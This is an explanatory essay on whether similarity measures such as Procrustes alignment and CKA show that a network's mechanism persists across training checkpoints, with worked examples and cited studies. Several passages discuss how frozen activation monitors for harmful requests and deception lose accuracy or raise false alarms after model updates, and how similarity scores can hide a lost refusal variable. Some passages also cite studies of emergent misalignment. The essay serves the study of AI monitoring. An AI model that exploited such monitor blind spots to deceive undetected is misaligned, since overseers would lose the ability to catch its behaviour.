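# Whether geometric alignment of representations shows that the same mechanism persists across training

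## What would it mean for a mechanism to persist across training?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the outputs improve by some measure. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete network that researchers can run and compare with earlier or later ones. Two checkpoints may be a few hundred steps apart in one run, or whole stages apart, as when a developer fine-tunes a text-predicting language model (trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) into a chat assistant.

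Researchers who compare two checkpoints often want to know whether the same internal process, or mechanism, produces a behaviour found in both. A common approach is to geometrically align the internal states of the two networks and treat a close match as evidence that the mechanism has persisted. The strength of that evidence depends on what the match measures and what "the same mechanism" means.

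### Activations and directions

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before and passes on a new list. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the list that travels from layer to layer is the residual stream, a running sum of what the layers so far have produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The representation of n inputs at one layer is a matrix with n rows and d columns, where each row contains the activations for one input and d is the width of the layer.

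Some properties of an input correspond to a position along a line through this space. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) finds a "safety direction" by averaging a model's activations over unsafe prompts and subtracting the average over safe ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a similar direction through training. It scores an activation x as w · x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. Only the component of x along w affects the score, so an activation can move a long way at right angles to w without changing the score.

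### Three claims that are easily run together

An early and a late checkpoint of a language model might both refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Calling them "the same" in this respect could mean any of three things.

The weakest sense of persistence is that the models before and after training behave alike, refusing at about the same rate when given the same prompts. One can test this without examining the network's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, defines drift purely as the difference, in percentage points, between how often a fine-tuned model and a reference model give aligned answers.

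A claim about geometry goes further, holding that the two checkpoints carry the same information in the same arrangement. Prompts that are close together at the early checkpoint should also be close together at the late one, and a distinction that can be read along one direction at the early checkpoint should be readable along a corresponding direction at the late one. Information and arrangement can fail to persist separately. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) took probes that had lost accuracy after a model update and trained replacements on the updated activations. The replacements recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information was still present but arranged so that the old probes could no longer read it as accurately.

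The claim that the refusal mechanism persists means that both checkpoints compute the same internal variables and that their later layers use them in the same way to produce the refusal. Suppose the early checkpoint's middle layers compute whether a request is harmful, and its later layers produce a refusal based on the result. Fine-tuning might then make the model refuse in response to certain phrases typical of harmful requests instead, while the middle layers still distinguish harmful from harmless requests as before. The behaviour on most prompts and the geometry of the middle layers would stay the same, but the harmfulness variable would no longer have a causal role, so changing it would change nothing downstream.

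Content can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small models so that a probe could reliably read chosen content from their activations, and found that replacing those activations barely changed what the models did.

### Why the difference matters

The first practical case is a probe that monitors a deployed model for harmful requests or signs of deception, using very little compute per input. The developer trains the probe on one checkpoint and keeps using it unchanged after the model changes.

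Duan tested such frozen probes across two open-weight chat models, four properties (harmfulness, high stakes, personal data and refusal) and twelve kinds of update. The study scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in under 4% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. In a follow-up test, a map fitted between the old and new activations without labels repaired all 111 damaged cases, though a case counted as repaired if the map recovered just half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

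Some probes transfer much better. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to chat and reasoning models that developers had trained from those bases. The safety direction had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUC on the main prompt set changed by no more than 0.027. Part of the turn was in directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which has little effect on a probe's performance. But a steady AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe still works at a fixed threshold, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's alarm threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then updated the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

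These findings concern behaviour on test prompts and geometry, and Duan says explicitly that the study is not mechanistic. Geometry may be enough for a probe that judges whether a prompt is harmful, because the information only has to lie along the probe's direction, whether or not the network goes on to use it. But a developer who relies on a probe to catch deception before it reaches the output is assuming that the mechanism has persisted, with evidence only about geometry. If further training has caused the network to use other variables to deceive, the old signal may still accompany deception on the test set but not on other inputs.

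The other case concerns dispositions, or standing tendencies such as giving honest or harmful advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining text differed in how it discussed AI and which then went through identical post-training. Under a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest conduct, the model with extra text about aligned AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text. Some effect of pretraining evidently lasted, but the rates do not show whether variables formed in pretraining still drive the answers or post-training built new ones from a better starting point. A researcher who has located a harmful disposition at an early checkpoint, and hopes to watch or remove it at a later one, needs the original variables to still be driving the answers.

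### Why raw coordinates may not match

Suppose two networks do the same thing in the same way. Their activations can still differ in every entry. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, shows this in a few lines of code. Let h be an activation, written as a row, and W the weights of the layer that reads it. Rotate the activation by a matrix Q and turn the weights back by the transpose of Q:

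(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

The next layer receives exactly what it received before. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make the same point for any invertible matrix, with its inverse applied to the weights. A number's position in the list therefore need not mean anything. Separately trained networks do end up in different coordinate systems. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) gives the example of two image classifiers of similar accuracy that place the same Persian cat at unrelated coordinates. Han notes that transformers allow this freedom to change coordinates only approximately, because some normalisation steps scale each coordinate separately and do not commute with every rotation.

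Checkpoints from a single run are easier to compare because the later network developed from the earlier one, so it is reasonable to start by using the same coordinates for both. This sometimes works. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four language models along seven fixed directions and detected dangerous fine-tuning across 468 checkpoints with an AUC of 0.989. In Dingeto's experiments, however, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Much depends on the kind of training. Tsatsos found that the activations of reinforcement-learning checkpoints hardly differed from those of their base models (a cosine of 0.9998 or higher for the same prompt), while training on a stronger model's reasoning traces lowered the cosine to between 0.79 and 0.96.

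### Fitting the map

Since one cannot know in advance how far the coordinates have shifted, researchers fit an alignment map from one checkpoint to the other. The standard choice is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Let A hold the earlier checkpoint's activations and B the later one's, for the same n inputs in the same order, one input per row, after subtracting each column's mean. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to

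minimise ‖AQ − B‖ over all d × d matrices Q with QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The constraint keeps all lengths and angles intact. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, credit the solution to Schönemann in 1966. It begins by expanding the square:

‖AQ − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QᵀAᵀB)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes AᵀB as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. Substituting and reordering turns the trace into tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU). The product VᵀQᵀU is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace reaches its maximum when that product is the identity. Hence

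Q = UVᵀ.

The alignment error is the distance that remains, usually expressed as a share of ‖B‖. Maystre and colleagues prove that this error is small when the two checkpoints give nearly the same dot product for every pair of inputs. If those dot products differ by at most δ in root-mean-square terms, the average squared distance after alignment is at most √(2d) · δ. A good fit therefore describes how inputs lie relative to one another. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) fits such a map at each layer between an original and a modified checkpoint, then applies it to the weights of the next layer.

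The same Q carries directions across. Let v be a direction at the earlier checkpoint, written as a column, so that Av lists the position of every input along it. At the later checkpoint one wants the direction that gives the same positions for the mapped activations AQ. That direction is Qᵀv, because

(AQ)(Qᵀv) = A(QQᵀ)v = Av.

In two dimensions, let Q be the quarter-turn that sends the row (3, 1) to (−1, 3). If v is the unit vector along the first axis, its dot product with the original row is 3. Its image Qᵀv points along the second axis, and its dot product with the turned row is also 3. Under a rotation, a difference between two class averages transforms by the same rule as a probe's weights. Under a general invertible map M, a difference of averages goes to Mᵀv but a probe's weights go to M⁻¹v, so a researcher has to decide which kind of direction v is.

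Qᵀv is called the mapped direction. A researcher can also estimate the direction for the same concept at the later checkpoint without using the map, which gives the re-estimated direction. The algebra does not guarantee that the two directions agree.

How far to trust Qᵀv depends on the inputs used to fit the map and the family of maps allowed. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that the data determine a Procrustes map only on the subspace that the sampled activations span. With 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, most of the space lies outside that subspace, and the map sends any part of v that lies there to an arbitrary image. As for the family of maps, a rotation undid only about half of the drift in Dingeto's experiments, and full recovery also required some stretching and shearing. A less restricted map can always match the fitting data at least as closely, but it may do so by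 distorting the geometry. When Maystre and colleagues applied film-genre classifiers to embeddings from later retrainings, aligning the embeddings by rotation worked better than using an unrestricted linear map.

### Other ways to compare two checkpoints

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representations are without fitting a map between them. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to the comparison of neural networks. For each network, they take the dot products between the representations of all pairs of inputs, then measure how well the two sets of dot products agree. For column-centred activation matrices A and B, linear CKA is ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖). The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cautions that, in general, the score shows similarity only on the inputs sampled.

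In model stitching, the researcher runs the early layers of one network, passes their activations through a fitted map into the later layers of the other, and measures how well the joined network performs. If it performs well, the later layers can use the map's output.

Patching replaces an activation during a run with one from a different run and measures how the output changes. When the two runs come from different checkpoints, the activation first has to pass through the alignment map. This tests whether a particular part of the representation has the same causal role in both checkpoints.

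Ablation removes a component or a direction from the activations to see what behaviour disappears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ablated what it calls the carrier of a harmful disposition. Ablating it while the disposition was forming prevented the disposition entirely, but ablating it afterwards removed only about a third. Either the trained model had other ways to produce the same behaviour or the later ablation was a weaker operation, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

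### The same at what level?

Even with perfect instruments, a researcher would have to choose a level of description before judging whether a mechanism is "the same". At the level of individual weights, almost nothing persists, since each training step changes them. Han's rotated network computes exactly the same thing as the original with different weights. The next level up consists of components, meaning particular neurons or attention heads (the units of a transformer that move information between positions in the text). The level above that consists of the variables a network computes, such as "this request is harmful" or "this name has already appeared", regardless of which components carry them. The highest level is the abstract algorithm, a series of steps that one could write down without mentioning a network.

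A mechanism can persist at one of these levels and not at another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studies, among other tasks, indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual components of the circuit changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. This counts as persistence if the goal is to explain how the model finds the name, but not if the goal is to switch off a particular attention head.

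If the description is too coarse, the claim becomes trivial, because any two checkpoints that complete the sentence correctly share the "algorithm" of completing it correctly. A useful description lies in between, specifying the variables and what later layers do with them. A rotation partly suits that level because it ignores which neuron carries which variable. But Procrustes fits Q using only A and B, which don't contain the weights that later layers use to read the activations.

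## What does a high similarity score between two checkpoints establish?

Linear CKA has the same limitation as Procrustes because it also depends only on the two activation matrices. For column-centred A and B, it equals ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖).

The smallest error that a rotation can leave has a formula of the same kind. Putting Q = UVᵀ into the expanded square turns the trace into the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. That sum is the nuclear norm of AᵀB, with the symbol ‖AᵀB‖∗, so

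minimum of ‖AQ − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖∗.

Both scores depend only on two tables, one for each checkpoint, that list the dot product of the activations for every pair of sampled inputs. If those tables stayed the same, further training could change the weights of every later layer, or what the network does on inputs outside the sample, without changing either score.

### A score of 0.9999 with the variable gone

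Suppose a layer has only three coordinates. Across inputs they are uncorrelated, with variances of 100, 25 and 1, and the later layers decide whether to refuse by reading the third. Further training leaves the first two coordinates as they were but replaces the third with independent noise of the same variance. In a large sample, after division by n, AᵀA and BᵀB both have 100, 25 and 1 on the diagonal and AᵀB has 100, 25 and 0, with zeros everywhere else. Hence

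CKA = (100² + 25²) / (100² + 25² + 1²) = 10,625 / 10,626 ≈ 0.9999

squared error = 126 + 126 − 2 × 125 = 2, which is 2/126 or about 1.6% of ‖B‖².

Either number would usually pass for an excellent fit. Yet the later activations contain no trace of the variable that controlled refusal, and no map, however flexible, could recover it. (The square root of 1.6% is 12.6%, so a paper that reports distances instead of squared distances would make the same fit look worse.)

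The loss barely lowers CKA because the third coordinate accounts for only 1/126 of the total variance, and CKA squares the variances, which cuts its share to 1/10,626. Rescaling all directions to equal variance first would lower CKA to 2/3. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of scores, in effect does this rescaling. But rescaling gives every direction the same weight, including thousands that may hold only noise. It also means that no invertible linear map changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that no such score can measure meaningful similarity when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, because some linear map will then carry almost any set of activations exactly onto almost any other.

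### Deleting components from BERT

Something close to the three-coordinate example happens in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's activations, starting with the directions along which the activations varied least. They measured how much useful information remained with a linear probe that classified sentences as positive or negative. They counted a similarity score as detecting the deletion if it gave a larger distance than it did between two BERT models that differed only in random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

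Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance was 50%, so by the time CKA detected a change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA looks best here, but it was too sensitive to random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

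Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores track differences in behaviour, using 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT. Only the fine-tuning seed varied, so the models were closely related, as checkpoints are. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The rank correlation between a model's distance from the best performer and its shortfall in accuracy was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. These correlations are surprising, given that the activations came from ordinary sentences, but they are far too weak to establish that any given pair of models works in the same way. When the pretraining seed varied too, no measure's correlation with accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning exceeded 0.13.

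*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, divides such tests into two kinds. Some compare similarity scores with differences in models' predictions, and others use sets of models built to be alike or different. Both kinds check a score against something outside the geometry, either predictions or training history, but neither directly tests whether the models use the same mechanism.

### The choice of inputs

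A sample of inputs can make two quite different computations look alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this for RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Neuroscientists use RSA to compare brains with one another and with neural networks. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists. RSA is closely related to CKA, and Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, cite a proof that the two are equivalent with suitable centring.

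The demonstration uses four kinds of object (birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles), each of which forms a cluster in a plane of two made-up features. One system maps the objects into a space of infinitely many dimensions, where the dot product between two objects depends on the distance between them in the original plane. The other maps them onto a circle, where the dot product depends on the angle between them as seen from the plane's origin. The two systems produce highly correlated geometries on a dataset of birds and bicycles, where objects that are far apart also lie in different directions from the origin. Although neither system changes, the correlation is low on a dataset of dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle do not correspond in this way.

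A set of prompts can have the same flaw. If every harmful prompt in the sample contains a phrase typical of harmful requests and no harmless prompt does, a layer that encodes harmfulness and a layer that encodes the phrase will arrange the prompts in much the same way. Held-out prompts from the same source won't help distinguish the two layers, because the phrase and the harm coincide there too. Dujmović and colleagues make the corresponding point about cross-validation. Harmful prompts without the phrase and harmless prompts with it would help.

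Even without a deliberate confound, a similarity score measured on one kind of input may not hold on another. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds and compared them on ordinary photographs and on 17 altered sets, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. The early layers were about as well aligned on the altered sets as on the photographs. The deeper layers were less aligned, most of all on the sets where accuracy dropped most.

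### Low scores with the function intact

If geometry tracked mechanism, a low score would at least be evidence that something important had changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that it need not be. They take a set of activations, copy it, and shift some of the points in the copy by a distance c along a single direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the shift has no effect on anything downstream. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy tends to

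ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D,

where ρ is the share of points that stay put, m is their mean, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The limit can be very small, and a single outlier is enough to produce it. Give the three-coordinate layer a fourth coordinate that later layers ignore, and let it be zero for all but one of 10,000 inputs. As the one exception grows, CKA between the old layer and the new one falls towards 0.0001. The exception does have to be extreme: at 90 times the length of a typical activation, CKA is still about 0.7.

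Outliers can also raise the score. If both checkpoints place the same few inputs very far from the rest, those inputs dominate both tables of dot products, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the checkpoints represent the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the high CKA between late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. They also describe an optimisation procedure that can raise or lower a network's CKA with little effect on what the network does.

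*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a change that can make a similarity score misleading even when nobody trained the network to do so. The paper's simplest network has four neurons that encode a position x on a circle. Neuron i has a preferred direction wᵢ, the four directions are 90° apart, and the activation is wᵢ · x, or zero if that is negative. Multiplying each activation by its wᵢ and adding the results gives back x exactly, whatever the orientation of the four directions. All four can therefore turn by the same angle without adding error, provided the readout turns with them.

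The geometry does change. If four inputs and the neurons' preferred directions are all at the compass points, each input activates one neuron and the dot product between any two inputs is 0. After the preferred directions turn by 45°, each input activates two neurons, and neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. By the formula above, the CKA between these two equally good codes is 0.82, well below the 0.9999 for the pair that had lost its refusal variable. No rotation of the activations turns one code into the other. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that ordinary gradient-based training can produce codes that keep drifting in this way, so the geometry of two checkpoints from one run could become less similar while both perform the same task equally well. The two codes are equally good only for tasks that treat all positions on the circle alike.

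### How similar would the checkpoints have looked anyway?

A CKA of 0.95 means little unless we know what the score would have been if no mechanism had persisted. Having few inputs relative to the number of dimensions raises the score even when the representations are unrelated. For example, two unrelated sets of 500 random activations in 4,096 dimensions, with no preferred direction, have nearly the same geometry because almost all the points in each set are nearly at right angles to one another. Their CKA is about d/(n + d), or 0.89, where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of dimensions. A rotation fitted to the 500 pairs leaves a squared error of only about 6%, and an unrestricted linear map leaves none. The effect is weaker in real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, but it doesn't disappear.

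Similarity scores become more stable with more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasizes near neighbours needed 30,000. But a stable score can still be too high. Two sets of random activations of width 4,096 would have a CKA of 0.29 even with 10,000 inputs.

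The remedy for a fitted map is to measure its error on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Kapoor et al. and Wu et al. both do this with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. On held-out points, the rotation between the two random sets would have a squared error of about 200%, the value for two unrelated point clouds of equal size. But held-out error doesn't reveal the lost refusal variable, because that fit is just as good on new inputs as on old ones.

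Checkpoints from one run also look alike because the later one inherited its weights from the earlier one. To see how much of a fit is due to this, a researcher can compare the fitted map with the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged. In the three-coordinate example, the identity map already achieves the 1.6%, so the rotation adds nothing. The film-genre experiment by Maystre and colleagues suggests how large the effect of inheritance can be. They trained one version of a recommendation model for each of four consecutive months, each time on the previous six months of ratings. When each retraining started from the first version's embeddings, the old genre classifiers did better than with any map fitted afterwards, and even better than classifiers retrained on the later embeddings.

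Another useful check is to refit the map after pairing each early activation with the late activation for a different, randomly chosen input. If the shuffled pairs fit nearly as well as the true ones, the map is flexible enough to fit arbitrary pairings. A stricter test shuffles only within categories, so that harmful prompts are paired with other harmful prompts. If this barely worsens the fit, the score reflects little more than the distance between the category averages.

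Finally, one can align the later checkpoint with a network that lacks the mechanism, such as an untrained one. Kapoor and colleagues found that the earliest layers of two image classifiers already aligned well without any training, since an untrained early layer does little more than apply a linear map to the image. Training sometimes lowered their score slightly. A network trained separately on the same task is also a good comparison. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA between separately trained image classifiers approached 1 as the layers grew wider, and that early layers did so at smaller widths. Two such networks may well share mechanisms, but they developed them separately, so a score near 1 between wide checkpoints is not evidence that a mechanism persisted.

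### Alignment arrives early

Kapoor and colleagues used cross-validated Procrustes to track alignment through training in four image-classifier designs on two datasets. Nearly all of the alignment between networks with different seeds appeared within the first epoch (the first full pass through the training images), well before accuracy levelled off. They then compared the checkpoint from each epoch with a fully trained network, which is closer to the comparison in question here, and the score again climbed steeply in the first epoch and flattened. If alignment reflected the mechanisms that a network ends up with, it should have kept rising for as long as the network kept improving.

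The pattern was similar in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Across 154 checkpoints, alignment between runs with different seeds peaked about 3% of the way through training, after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and then stayed level or fell slightly. Next-word prediction kept improving until training ended at 300 billion tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that data statistics and architectural biases, rather than the final solution to the task, drive alignment. The timing alone doesn't quite prove this, because a network can learn a good part of its task in one epoch, and they did not measure when within the first epoch alignment rose. They also concede that representations may keep changing later in ways their measures don't detect.

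A checkpoint from early in training can align well with the finished network even though the finished network does things the early one cannot. Either the geometry has settled by then and everything the network learns afterwards fits inside it, or the geometry is still changing and Procrustes is too coarse to register the change. Under both explanations, a high similarity score does not establish that the finished network's mechanisms persisted from the early checkpoint, because some of them did not exist yet.

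### What a good score supports

Similarity scores are still informative. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image models and tested how well various measures separate families that differ in architecture or type of training. With linear CKA, the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families by 3.9 standard deviations, and RSA did equally well. Unrestricted linear maps separated the families less clearly. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) gives another reason to keep the map rigid. It simulated data from each of several candidate models and tested whether a flexible fitting procedure could identify which model had produced them. The procedure succeeded less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated judgements. A good fit by a rotation is therefore better evidence of a shared geometry than an equally good fit by an arbitrary linear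 map.

A small Procrustes error also guarantees something definite about directions. Let v be a direction of length 1 at the earlier checkpoint and Qᵀv the mapped direction at the later one. For each input, compare its position along v before the update with its position along Qᵀv afterwards. Averaged over the sample, the squared difference between the two readings can't exceed the total squared error per input:

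(1/n) ‖Av − BQᵀv‖² ≤ (1/n) ‖AQ − B‖².

In the three-coordinate example, the right-hand side is 2. The first coordinate has a variance of 100, so its two readings can differ by at most 2% of that variance. The limit is 8% for the second coordinate and 200% for the third, which is no guarantee. A good overall score therefore guarantees close agreement on any variable whose variance is large compared with the remaining error. A probe for deception may well read a direction with a tiny share of the variance in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, so its developer would do better to measure the error along that direction than to report the total.

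The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If the whole 1.6% error were concentrated in 1% of the prompts, the activations for those prompts would be off by more than the typical length of an activation, and those could be the rare prompts that a monitor is meant to catch.

Maystre and colleagues bound the alignment error when dot products nearly agree, but in high dimensions the bound is small only if the dot products agree very closely. They give an example in which the error reaches the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. For activations of length 1 and width 4,096, the bound on the average squared distance is about 90 times the typical disagreement between dot products. To guarantee an average squared distance of 0.05, the dot products would have to agree to within about 0.0006. A particular pair of checkpoints may align much better than this worst case, which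 is a reason to measure the error directly.

Maystre and colleagues also tested a use that needs only the inputs' relative positions. For each of the 5,000 most-rated films, they looked up the 100 most similar films by comparing embeddings from a later version of their model with embeddings from the first. Without alignment, the search failed. Aligning the embeddings with a rotation recovered more of the right films than any other alignment method they tried. They credit this to rotation preserving every distance and angle in the later embeddings.

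## Can hidden states and function come apart?

A misleading similarity score might be a rare accident, or it might reflect a loose connection between a network's hidden states and its function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) settles this question for two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough that every set of weights that solves a given task can be described. The first layer multiplies an input column vector x by a weight matrix W₁ to give the hidden state h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by a weight matrix W₂ to give the output W₂W₁x. The network's function, meaning the output it gives for each input, therefore depends only on the product W₂W₁.

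### One function, many hidden layers

Take any invertible matrix Q and make the substitution

W₁ → QW₁, W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

The two matrices cancel, as in Han's rotated network, so every output stays the same even though every hidden state changes from h to Qh. Unlike Han's rotation, Q need not preserve lengths and angles, so the geometry can change too.

Consider a network that copies two numbers from input to output, with W₁ = W₂ = [1 0; 0 1], where a semicolon separates the rows. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Now let

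Q = [1 3; 0 1], Q⁻¹ = [1 −3; 0 1].

The first hidden state is still (1, 0), but the second becomes (3, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.95. The new readout, Q⁻¹, maps (3, 1) to (3 − 3 × 1, 1) = (0, 1), the same output as before.

On a large sample of inputs whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.71, and the best rotation leaves a squared error of 53%. The second layer still recovers the same two variables from the hidden state, but along different directions. An unrestricted linear map would recover Q exactly and fit perfectly. CKA can be even lower in wider layers. If the original layer varies equally in all d directions, some choice of Q can push CKA down towards 1/√d, which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096.

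Hidden states can also change in ways that Q doesn't capture, without changing the network's function. Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the training data but don't matter, and directions that never occur in the data. The hidden layer can carry any amount of irrelevant information. It can even mix that information into the part of the hidden state that the readout uses, as long as another part cancels it at the output.

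### One hidden layer, two functions

In the reverse case, two networks have identical hidden states but compute different functions. Both keep W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], but one has the readout [1 0; 0 1], which copies the hidden state, and the other has [0 1; 1 0], which swaps its coordinates. The input (1, 0) produces the output (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. Because their hidden states are identical on every input, CKA is 1 and the alignment error is 0, and no choice of inputs or alignment map would change either score.

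A behavioural test would usually reveal the difference, but not if the two coordinates are equal on every test input. For example, both networks turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Suppose the first hidden coordinate records whether a request is harmful, the second records whether it contains a phrase typical of harmful requests, and the first output controls refusal. The copying network then refuses harmful requests, while the swapping network refuses requests that contain the phrase. If every test prompt is both harmful and contains the phrase, or neither, the two networks match perfectly in geometry and behaviour.

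### Which solutions fix the geometry?

A network can solve the same task in many ways. Braun and colleagues divide these solutions into four classes, some more constrained than others. All four reach the lowest possible training error, and three also minimise an additional quantity. In the table, X holds the training inputs, one per column, and the similarity matrix contains the dot products that CKA compares.

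| Class of solution | What else it minimises | Does the task fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

Least-squares solutions ignore input directions that never occurred in training, but this does not constrain the hidden states for the training inputs, because the minimised quantity depends only on the product W₂W₁. Solutions in the last two classes minimise sums with a separate term for each layer. In the copying example, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the training inputs, both sums equal 4 for the original network and 22 after the substitution with Q. They would stay at 4 if Q were a rotation or reflection, and any other Q raises them. Minimising either sum therefore fixes the lengths of the hidden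 states and the angles between them, but not their orientation.

The two minimum-norm classes match when the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction), but not in general. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories such as "alive" and "plant". Each item is input as a random vector. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden states. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between hidden states reflect both the hierarchy and accidental similarities between the input vectors. For the general class, the researchers found weights that arrange the hidden states in the shape of an elephant while the network still classifies every item correctly. None of the structure in the resulting similarity matrix reflects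 the hierarchy.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which weights the network happens to have.

### A random walk through the solutions

To see how this freedom affects common measurements, Braun and colleagues simulated networks that move from one solution to another. They trained each network, which had six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs, on four examples. At each of 100 steps, they changed the weights at random while keeping the network within its class of solution, so its outputs on the training data stayed the same.

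They first measured linear predictivity, the accuracy with which a linear regression predicts one system's activations from another's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare artificial networks with brains. Pairs of networks with the same function scored slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions, but the class of solution mattered more. A least-squares network predicted the hidden states of networks with other functions better than either kind of minimum-norm network did. Predicting a least-squares network from a minimum-norm one gave the lowest scores, even when both had the same function.

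Braun and colleagues explain that task-agnostic hidden layers keep irrelevant information that task-specific layers have discarded, so a regression from the task-specific layers cannot predict it. Having so few examples probably exaggerates the effect, because an unrestricted linear map can fit almost any four points in a layer of 16 neurons, and the paper appears to score each regression on the inputs used to fit it. The ranking of the classes may therefore matter more than the size of the scores.

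Comparing similarity matrices was no more reliable for task-agnostic solutions. The correlations between the matrices fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. The correlations stayed constant between task-specific solutions, but they were below 1 between the two minimum-norm classes even when the function was the same.

In another simulation, the researchers tested a frozen probe by fitting a linear decoder to give the right outputs from the hidden states at the first step, then leaving it unchanged. Its error rose quickly during the walk, while the network's own output remained correct because W₂ changed in step with W₁. This happens even in the minimum-norm classes, where the hidden states only rotate. An alignment map would fully restore the decoder's accuracy there, since a rotation maps one solution's hidden states exactly onto another's.

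### Elephants in a digit classifier

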